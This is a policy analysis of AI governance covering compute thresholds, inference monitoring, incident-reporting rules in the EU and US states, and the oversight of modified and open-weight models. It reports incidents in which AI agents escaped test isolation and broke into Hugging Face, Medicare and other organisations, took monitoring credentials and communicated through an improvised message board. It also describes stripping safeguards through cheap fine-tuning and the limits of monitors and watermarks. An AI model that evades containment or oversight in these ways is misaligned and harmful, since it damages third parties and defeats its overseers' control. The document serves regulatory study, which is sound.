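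Data centres outside the regulator's territory are a bigger obstacle, particularly for the EU, since most data centres are outside its borders. The AI Office can still demand documents from any provider that sells a model in the EU, wherever the model was trained. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary arrangement in which providers ask their cloud companies for usage records and submit them as proof of compliance. Honest providers would have reason to agree if this shortened an investigation, and the AI Office could look more closely at those that refused. The arrangement would not cover a developer that stays out of the EU market and keeps its model private.

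The United States has more reach because its export controls follow the chips. Under the November rule, a covered American chip remains subject to control even inside a server built by a foreign company. This reach depends on foreign developers continuing to need American technology, and China is building its own chip industry. A training run on Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre would fall outside both the American rule and the EU's inspection powers, and foreign regulators might not learn of it until the developer released the model.

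## Monitoring models in use and reporting incidents

A company running a model can log every request, how much computation the answer took and, if the model is an agent, each tool it used. Most of this information stays inside the company. Governments get a small part of it through reviews before release, incident reports, complaints, whistleblowers and inspections.

Companies also run models internally for testing and research before any customer has access. Some of the most serious known incidents of 2026 happened at this stage, and lawyers disagree on whether EU law covers it.

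### Review before release

China's 2023 interim measures require a company to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration before it launches a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The company applies through the administration's provincial office. In the main tests, described in TC260's 2024 technical document, the company prepares at least 2,000 questions and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones.

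These tests mostly concern content, including political content, so a model could pass them and still be very good at breaking into computers. The measures also apply only to services for the public, so a company testing a model internally doesn't have to file it.

The United States has worked on a voluntary review. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported on 29 July that the government was close to a final framework for evaluating advanced models before their public release. It was still uncertain how the review would work, which models would count as frontier, and whether companies could really decline. It is unclear whether the government has since adopted it.

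### Twenty ways to govern a running model

*Beyond Training*, the September 2026 paper that treats compute thresholds as a pre-screen, also lists twenty mechanisms for governing inference. Six monitor what a model is doing, seven verify that the monitoring evidence is true, and seven limit what the model can do. It rates each mechanism's readiness based on the products of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

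| Readiness | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technology in commercial use | 15 | Counting tokens per request, tracing requests to an account, filtering outputs, limiting agents' permissions, an off switch |
| Two to three years away | 2 | Proof from secure hardware of which model ran |
| Five to ten years away | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy used by each request |

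The count of 15 is somewhat generous because a mechanism gets the top rating if a major provider sells the underlying technology, even if a regulator could not yet rely on it. A second rater checked seven of the twenty ratings, agreed with five, and was one step more cautious about the other two. Those two, signed records of an agent's tool use and inspection of a model's written reasoning, were both in the top group.

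The ratings also depend on who is trying to cheat. The paper covers adversaries at three levels of ability in four roles: the developer, the company that deploys the model, the user, and anyone who fine-tunes it. None of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against a state-level deployer. Token counts, for example, help a provider notice a customer who sends ten million requests overnight. They are much less useful to a regulator who suspects the provider, because the provider writes the logs and could lie about which model it is running.

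The mechanisms are therefore feasible mainly for companies to monitor their customers. To supervise the companies, a regulator would need inspections, outside auditors or the verification technology that is still some years away.

### Privacy and detection

Detailed logs help investigators but also expose what people ask a chatbot about their health, work and relationships. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, according to *Beyond Training*, and approved customers can choose to have nothing kept. Google keeps its logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. If a hospital discovered a break-in 45 days after a criminal planned it with a chatbot, logs kept for 30 days would already have been deleted.

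Automatic screening can spot misuse sooner, but attackers are so rare that most alarms will be false. Suppose a provider has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are planning a cyberattack. A classifier that detects 95% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 950 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of flagged users would be attackers.

A second check could reduce the intrusion. If it confirmed 90% of the flagged attackers and only 1% of the flagged innocent users, staff would have to read the conversations of about 1,850 users, nearly half of them attackers. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. An attacker could also spread requests over many accounts so that no single account looked suspicious. The provider could counter this by checking every customer's identity, but then nobody could use the model anonymously.

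The case for automatic screening by the provider, with human review of the few accounts that fail several checks, is fairly strong, and much stronger than the case for sending the logs to a government. A regulator can use totals to learn how often a model is misused, and can ask for the records of a particular case when it investigates one.

### What companies have to report

The EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, and the American state laws require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents".

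| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice, for companies that signed it | The same, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | First report within 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other cases | Same |
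| California | Injury or death from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the urgent case, a police or public safety authority |
| New York, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
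| Illinois, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The EU has a separate rule for high-risk systems such as hiring software. Their providers must report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened, normally within 15 days and within two days in urgent cases, according to the law firm Freshfields.

Because the deadlines are short, the first report will have gaps. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Code of Practice requires a company to state what it doesn't yet know and to give as much detail as the severity of the incident warrants. The full report also covers any patterns in the company's monitoring data that may be connected to the incident, including near misses. A near miss without a serious incident doesn't have to be reported.

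Under California's definition, deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher. If an agent stole a company's private files and nobody was hurt, the developer would usually not have to report the theft unless the damage passed $1 billion or the agent had deceived the developer in this way. The same theft might count as serious harm to property under the EU's AI Act, but the Act does not define how serious the harm must be.

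### The AI Office's powers and first requests

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had five main powers over providers of general-purpose models, which Wilson Sonsini lists:

- request information and documents;
- get access to a model to evaluate it;
- require the provider to correct a failure or reduce a risk;
- in serious cases, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled;
- impose fines.

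Stan notes that refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine. Another regulation, in force since 10 August, covers how providers must give access to a model, how the Commission picks independent experts, and how companies can respond to preliminary findings (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

The AI Office also opened three channels for outsiders. Anyone can file a complaint, people who work with a provider can report it confidentially, and downstream firms can report a provider that has not given them what the Act requires. National authorities, which check finished AI systems, are behind schedule. Member states had until August 2025 to name their single contact point to the Commission, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

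The AI Office has relied mainly on informal technical talks with providers and plans to use formal powers when talks are not enough, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026). Limited staffing is probably part of the reason. The unit that enforces the rules for advanced models had 36 people when those powers took effect, The Next Web reported.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler (2026), a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office expected companies to have worked out whether their models were general-purpose or posed systemic risk, prepared their documentation, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Providers of systemic-risk models were also asked about their duties to evaluate models, reduce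 risks, report incidents and maintain security.

The Commission did not publish a list of recipients of its information requests. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among more than 30 recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said some providers got no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Both accounts can be true, but outsiders can't check the total.

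### Hugging Face and the Claude breaches

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards switched off. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes much of the activity to an internal-only research model, though GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

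OpenAI had warnings weeks before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team noticed that models under test were reaching the internet (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty let the test continue. The agents later ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained passwords and keys inside OpenAI, including those for the monitoring tool.

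Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the breach from "a company blog post", according to Yicai. This seems wrong about the AI Office. A Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the office of their incidents before they became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) also reports that OpenAI notified the office about the Hugging Face incident. Benifei's complaint more fairly describes what parliamentarians and the public knew.

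The EU's reporting duty had applied since August 2025, though the Commission could not yet enforce it in July. If the Code's deadline for a cybersecurity breach applied, OpenAI had five days from learning that its models were involved. It is unclear whether it met that deadline. The deadline would not have applied to the May and June warnings, because these were near misses. A duty to report escapes from a test environment, even harmless ones, might have prompted the AI Office to ask questions before the break-in.

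It is unclear whether California's SB 53, in force since January, covers the best-known AI incident of the year. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. The law's deception clause might still apply, because the agents got around OpenAI's controls. OpenAI could answer that evading isolation is different from deceiving the developer, or that the incident did not show a higher catastrophic risk.

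In a similar case, one of Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Anthropic also told the Commission before the public knew, but it is unclear how long the company had known. The same questions apply about what "serious" means and about models under test.

### The incidents that companies did not report

Outside researchers, rather than OpenAI, revealed another case in September. They said OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with the company but had received no formal report.

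OpenAI also filed no report about a German-language website that its agents had used as an improvised message board. Euractiv infers that the company may read "serious incident" narrowly. That is plausible, but both omissions could also be lawful, since neither case involved obvious serious harm. OpenAI and the researchers disagreed about what had happened, and a company won't report an event it considers harmless, so a regulator needs complaints from outsiders as well as company reports.

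Australia's government also learned late that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The breach happened in June, and the government was not told until September, according to "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) lists the portal breach among OpenAI's agent incidents. It is unclear whether the agent was running as part of a test, and therefore whether the EU's research exemption could apply.

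Under the rules in the table, even a prompt report would have gone to Brussels or California. None of those rules requires a developer to notify an organisation attacked by its model, or that organisation's government. Australia could have learned of the breach from its own security staff, from OpenAI, or from a foreign regulator that chose to pass it on. A duty to warn victims would be simple to add and useful even if the damage was minor, because the victim could then close the gap in its defences.

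### Does a model under test count?

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU. Huxiu concludes that the duties to evaluate models, secure them and report incidents might not apply to a model that its developer never meant to release. On this reading, the research model behind much of the Hugging Face breach was outside the Act.

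OpenAI's case is easier for the Commission because it involved GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had already placed that model on the EU market, its duties applied even though the incident happened in a test. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If a company ran the same test with only unreleased models and caused the same damage, it would have a good argument that it did not have to report the incident to the AI Office.

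Some arguments support a wider reading. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and the Act requires providers to notify the Commission before release if a model will cross the compute threshold. A legal analysis cited in *Beyond Training* concludes that the Act covers AI systems used inside a company, with only narrow exceptions. The research exemption is meant to let developers experiment, and that hardly requires freeing them from responsibility when an experiment results in a break-in to someone else's servers.

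The purpose supports the wider reading, but the definition's wording supports the narrower one, at least for a model that stays in the laboratory. California avoids part of this problem because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, and large developers must report on the risks of internal use. The EU could do the same by tying the incident duty to training above the threshold instead of to release.

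### The EU inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents after the summer's incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In a speech on 14 October, Virkkunen said the AI Office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One security question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The AI Act's scientific panel had held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents five days earlier.

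The Commission also asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any EU-based organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission says only that it has sent requests and is assessing the replies.

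The same sources suggest that the Commission could deal with the research exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The question would then be whether OpenAI should have foreseen a breach, rather than whether it reported one on time, and the ignored warnings of May and June would matter a great deal. The companies could still argue that the Act did not apply to models under test. It is also unclear whether the Commission could fine them for conduct before 2 August. A formal case would at least force the Commission to take a position on the exemption, and companies could challenge that position in court.

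### Sorting the reports

A broader duty to report would produce more reports, many of them about minor events. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, treats how to sort incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It also recommends that the state ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors to the study have since moved to organisations with a stake in these choices, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services.

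Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe unauthorised access to outside databases as a risk that has become real. Yet such an incident may not meet SB 53's definition, so the state might not receive a report of it. Widening the definition would fix this only if officials could quickly pick out the urgent cases.

The Office of Emergency Services should rank incident reports by how urgently they need action, as well as by severity. Suppose it receives three reports on the same morning. A chatbot contributed to a death two weeks ago, and the company has withdrawn it. An agent has copied a few harmless files from a university and is still running. Another company has found a way around its model's safeguards that probably works on its competitors' models too. The death is the most serious event and needs a full investigation, but that can start in the afternoon because the chatbot has been withdrawn.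 The office should first make sure that someone stops the agent, then warn the other developers without publishing the method.

How quickly the office can act also depends on what a report contains. The office could act on the second case only if the company had stated that the agent was still running, and on the third only if it had named the kind of safeguard that failed. A short form with these facts, due within a day or two, would be more useful for sorting cases than a complete account after 15 days. Investigators could ask for a complete account once they knew which cases needed one.

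## Following a model into products, modified versions and open releases

A faulty AI product often runs on a model that another company built. A bank might use a chatbot from a software firm, which fine-tuned a model from a third company. To trace a fault, an investigator needs to find out which model the product uses, who has changed it and what each company knew. EU law puts duties on the model's provider and, if the changes are large enough, on the software firm as well. If the provider has published the weights, the investigator also depends on what the people who modified them chose to record.

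### What providers must tell downstream developers

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep two sets of documents. One is the technical documentation that the AI Office can request. The provider has to give the other set to downstream developers without waiting for a request. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists its contents:

- the model's intended tasks and acceptable-use policy;
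- its architecture, number of parameters, and types of input and output;
- instructions and tools for building it into a product;
- the type and origin of the training and test data, and how the provider selected it.

A firm building a hospital chatbot could learn from these documents that the provider forbids using the model for diagnosis. But it might not learn how much compute the provider used to train the model, which can matter if the firm wants to modify it.

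The FAQ describes no matching duty for downstream developers to report faults to the provider. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can notice some problems in the traffic, but otherwise relies on customer complaints. Suppose a model gives dangerous drug dosing advice once in every 200,000 conversations, and 500 firms each have 20,000 conversations a month on their products. A typical firm would see the fault about once every ten months and might dismiss it as a fluke. If every firm reported each case, the provider would receive about 50 reports a month. Providers can write a reporting duty into their contracts, and a regulator could require one for products with many users.

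A downstream developer can also become responsible for a model it has not changed. If a company outside the EU supplies a model for a product that another firm sells in the EU, the European Commission normally treats the foreign company as the model's provider. But if that company has clearly ruled out use in the EU, the firm that brings the model in becomes the provider. A start-up that overlooked this exclusion would have to document a training run it knows almost nothing about.

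### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act does not specify when a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson says that many European businesses modify existing models and should not be unduly burdened for small changes.

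The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so anyone who uses more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it becomes a provider. The table applies the design-based formula to three possible modifications. The costs assume 40% utilisation and Heim and Koessler's price of $1.80 per chip-hour.

| Training tokens added | Compute | Share of the original | Approximate cost | New provider? |
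|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.007% | $3,000 | No |
| 100 billion | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.7% | $300,000 | No |
| 6 trillion | 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP | 40% | $18 million | Yes |

The Commission made the threshold relative because the same training data takes more compute on a larger model. With ordinary training, the number of parameters cancels out, so the rule in effect covers modifiers who used more than a third as much data as the original developer. A fixed compute threshold would have applied to modifiers of large models at much smaller amounts of data than to modifiers of small ones.

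A modifier that neither knows the original model's total training compute nor can estimate it has to use a substitute threshold, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 otherwise. For the 400-billion-parameter model, the substitute is less than a third of the real threshold. A firm that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP on a modification would therefore become a provider only if it could neither find out nor estimate the original total. This penalises the modifier for the original provider's secrecy. Requiring providers to tell modifiers the total on request would solve this.

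A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training-data summary cover only the data it added. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the European Commission presumes that the new version is one too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet all the duties for that tier.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the one-third threshold, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. The test also compares each modification only with the model it started from. If four firms in turn each added a fifth of the original compute, the final version would have used 80% more training compute than the original, but no firm would have crossed the threshold.

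### How little training it takes to change the risk

Removing a model's safeguards takes far less than a third of the compute used to train it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) summarises several experiments from 2023. In one, researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with less than $200 of compute. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Another group did something similar with roughly 100 examples. A third found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards, so a firm could weaken them by accident.

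A third of the training cost of the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model would be about $2.6 million, roughly 13,000 times what those researchers spent. The one-third rule therefore can't show whether a modified model will still refuse dangerous requests.

It may be a better guide to new abilities. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) points out that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. Removing a model's refusals raises the risk by exposing abilities it already had, so its capability tier should stay the same.

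Some open models have few safeguards to remove. The British and American government testing institutes examined the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). They did so after its launch on 16 July 2026 and before the planned release of its weights later that month. K3 performed well below the leading American models but better than any previous open-weight model. Its safeguards did not block the development of attack code or offensive operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

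Most people who fine-tune a model change nothing that matters for safety, so it would make little sense to treat them all as providers. The original provider is better placed to deal with the removal of safeguards. The Commission justifies the heavier duties for large modifications partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how those modifications will change the systemic risk. But a provider can easily foresee a $200 fine-tuning run, so its risk assessment for an open release should assume that someone will remove the safeguards.

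### Judging a modified model by its behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues, whose study the Commission's Joint Research Centre published, propose looking at how much a model's behaviour has changed instead of how much compute the change took. Their preferred method uses ability profiles like those of ADeLe, the scheme with annotated demand levels described earlier. A tester measures the original and the modified model on four broad abilities and adds up the differences:

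distance = |change in ability 1| + |change in ability 2| + |change in ability 3| + |change in ability 4|

If the distance exceeds a set threshold, the modified version could count as a new model. An alternative is to use only the largest single change. Invented scores show how the two measures differ:

| Version | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Ability 4 | Sum of changes | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
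| Original | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | | |
| Slightly better at everything | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Much better at one thing | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Safeguards removed | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because successive changes in the same direction add up, which would help with a chain of small modifications. A regulator worried about one dangerous ability would do better with the largest change. Neither measure detects the last version in the table, the one that cheap fine-tuning produces. The study suggests profiling what the model tends to do (its "propensities") as well as what it can do, but leaves this to later work.

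The other method compares the two models' answers question by question. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the study uses a score called CAPA that corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose both models answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they were unrelated, they would agree on about 65% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8, plus a small amount for choosing the same wrong answer). If they agree on 95%, the score is 0.86, and the modification has changed little. If they agree on 70%, the score is 0.13, and they behave almost like unrelated models despite having the same accuracy.

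This method depends heavily on the choice of questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider that a weakness, but it is an advantage for safety testing. A tester could give both versions the same 200 dangerous requests and see, for example, that one refuses 190 and the other five. CAPA was designed for multiple-choice questions, but a simple count of refusals would be enough for this comparison.

Testing every modified model would be expensive, so the study also considers cheaper indicators, such as the cost of the modification or the amount and variety of data. These can miss important changes. For example, quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision so that a model fits on cheaper hardware, can change a model's behaviour, but neither compute nor data measures how much. To find out which indicators work, researchers would have to modify a range of models by different amounts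 and measure the results. The study describes how to do this but does not report having done it, and it leaves the thresholds to policymakers. For now, the Commission's compute test is the only one of these indicators that a company can apply. For modified versions with many users, it would be useful to also test how the model responds to a short set of dangerous requests.

### What an open release leaves on record

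A provider that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its ability to follow the model. Toh and Jain write that when a model runs on a company's own servers, the company can monitor use, limit requests, cut off a customer, update the safeguards and withdraw the model. None of this works on a copy that someone else has downloaded. That leaves public records, mostly on sites such as Hugging Face, for following the model.

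| Record | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | How often people fetched the files from that site | How many copies are running, and for whom |
| Declared parent model | Which model the uploader claims to have started from | False or missing declarations, and versions nobody uploads |
| Licence | The terms of use | Whether anyone follows them |
| Checksum | Whether two files are identical | Any link to a version with even slightly different weights |

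Public repositories host millions of models, and a substantial share are modified versions of a fairly small number of originals, according to Toh and Jain. In principle, an investigator can trace any version back to its original through the parent models that uploaders declare, but it is unclear how many of these declarations are missing or wrong. If 90% of uploaders named the parent correctly, an investigator could trace a model five generations down back to the original only 59% of the time (0.9^5). Merged models have several parents, which makes errors more likely.

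Investigators can sometimes identify the undeclared model that another was built from by comparing how the two behave. A very high CAPA score between them would suggest a common origin, though a model trained on another's outputs might also score highly. The comparison requires access to both models, so it cannot find private copies, and a careful criminal would remove the safeguards from a private copy.

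*Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reported that Moonshot attached a restrictive licence to the weights of Kimi K3. The licence creates a legal obligation, which gives Moonshot grounds to act against a business that publicly breaks the terms, but it will not deter someone who is already planning a crime. A bill of materials has the same weakness, since only honest companies fill it in accurately.

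### The EU exemption for open models

EU law exempts some providers that publish their weights from preparing technical documentation for the authorities and information for downstream developers. Those outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. Exempt providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, because publishing weights reveals little about either.

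To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights together with information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission considers a licence too restrictive if it allows only research, or if it requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. The provider also must not make money from access, for instance by charging commercial users or by offering the model only on its own website with advertisements. It can still verify users' identities for security, and it can forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety if the restrictions are proportionate.

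The exemption does not cover systemic-risk models. If the invented 70-billion-parameter model (6.3 × 10^24 FLOP) met the conditions, it would normally qualify, whereas the 400-billion-parameter one would have all the duties of a closed model. This limit is sensible because mistakes with the most capable open models could do the most harm. But some of the duties are very hard to carry out after an open release. The provider has to track serious incidents and reduce risks throughout the model's life, yet it cannot see how people use their copies or correct those copies, so most of the risk reduction has to happen before publication.

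### Removing an ability before release

Moonshot took this approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, launched in October 2026. The company removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning environments but kept general programming. It explained that its open releases should not advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

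Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. They also kept its score below that of DeepSeek's model, which the uncut version would have overtaken, so Moonshot met its own aim on this test. But the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3. A model that is very good at understanding and writing code can apparently work out a lot about attacking software without studying attacks, and no developer could remove that ability without making the model worse at programming. Moonshot did not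 want to weaken the model's programming. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2%.

The cuts should be harder to reverse than a trained refusal, because a modifier has to teach the model something instead of unblocking what it already knows. How much harder is unclear. Security researchers publish a great deal about software flaws, and someone could fine-tune the model on that material using a tiny fraction of its training compute, far below the one-third threshold.

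Moonshot also notes that open models help defenders check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Removing cyber material also reduces this benefit. A provider with a closed model can avoid some of this trade-off by giving approved security firms a more permissive version, as OpenAI does with Astra, but an open release gives everyone the same version.

### Labels on what a model produces

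Even when nobody can trace a model, a regulator may still be able to trace its output. The EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect. Under the July 2026 amendment, this duty applies from 2 December 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Businesses must disclose deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest from 2 August 2026. The Commission's guidelines exempt some output from these duties, such as technical material that stays inside a company. They also interpret "deepfake" broadly enough to include a realistic scene that never happened. In June, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice with practical steps for complying (European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026)).

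China has labelling standards in force, and version 2.0 of its safety framework stressed that people should be able to trace AI-made content to its source. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, reports that the framework also called for deepfake detection tools where officials publish information or courts collect evidence. Such tools are a useful backup to labels, because a forger is unlikely to leave a label in place.

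Visible labels are easy to crop out, and a screenshot does not copy the hidden information attached to an image file. A watermark is more durable because it is part of the content. One method for text uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two halves at each step, then makes the model favour one half. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would be favoured words, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a count of 140 would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

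The signal weakens quickly when someone edits the text. If another program rewrites 140 of the 200 words, the 60 that survive would contain about 42 favoured words and the new ones about 70. The total of 112 is less than two standard deviations above average, which is too small a difference to prove anything. A short message has the same problem even without editing.

Open weights cause a more basic difficulty because the watermark in this example comes from the software that picks each word, and anyone who runs their own copy of the model can switch that step off. Developers can try to train a watermark into the weights, but further training may weaken it. Labels are therefore most useful for content from people who have no reason to hide its origin. They help little with the dangers the higher tiers are meant to address, since a criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's network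 does not publish the model's output.

### Tiers for users

Toh and Jain would restrict who can obtain a powerful model in the first place. Most rules on capability tell the developer what to do, whereas their proposal has a public body decide who may use a model and on what terms. It has three tiers:

- AI for Learning: small models that anyone can download and use anonymously.
- AI for Exploration: more capable models for researchers and businesses, with registration and monitoring that increase with capability.
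- Full-Scale Frontier AI: the most capable models, available only to approved organisations, with full records of use and no public weights.

The public body would rate each model on its capability, its autonomy, the fields it is used in, and its declared use and safety record. The highest tier on any of these measures would apply, so a model of moderate ability could move to the top tier because it acts for long periods without supervision. The autonomy scale runs from 0, for a model that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or create further agents. The assessors would also check whether a model's safeguards still work after deliberate fine-tuning. This is the right test for an open release, and the EU's one-third rule does not provide it.

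Taking the highest rating makes overclassification likely, as it does in China's draft grading standard. Under the proposal, a system offered for operational use in finance is at least Tier 3, so a simple program that sorts a bank's emails could face the same restrictions as GPT-6 Astra. The paper expresses the scheme in mathematical notation but assigns no values to the boundaries, so an assessor could not yet apply it. The scheme would be more workable if the field of use counted only for models above some minimum level of capability.

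Under Toh and Jain's scheme, Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably fall into the top tier because of its coding results, which would have barred Moonshot from publishing the weights. Keeping the weights closed would have preserved the ability to withdraw the model, but prevented the local use, outside research and independent auditing that open weights allow. Toh and Jain accept that their scheme would also concentrate powerful AI in fewer hands. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and to act if the evidence changed. Models have become far better at cyberattacks since then, which strengthens the case for restricting the most capable ones.

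The scheme would also need countries to cooperate. Toh and Jain expect some weights to leak and some developers to publish theirs regardless, and claim only that restrictions would make this rarer and more expensive. If 19 of 20 leading developers kept their weights private and one published, anyone could download that developer's model. The restrictions would still delay open access to the abilities of the best closed models, giving defenders time to repair their systems.

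## Coverage and its costs to innovation

A government that lowers a compute threshold or widens its monitoring will catch more of the dangerous models, but it will also put duties on more models that would never have hurt anyone. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how many harmless models it adds for each dangerous one, and on what the duties cost compared with the harm they prevent.

### The break-even point

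Suppose ten of the models on the market are dangerous. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers 10 models and catches seven of the dangerous ones. A threshold of 10^25 covers 40 models and catches nine. Lowering the threshold therefore adds 30 models and two catches. If the duties cost c per covered model and each extra catch prevents harm worth h, the lower threshold pays when

2h > 30c, or h > 15c

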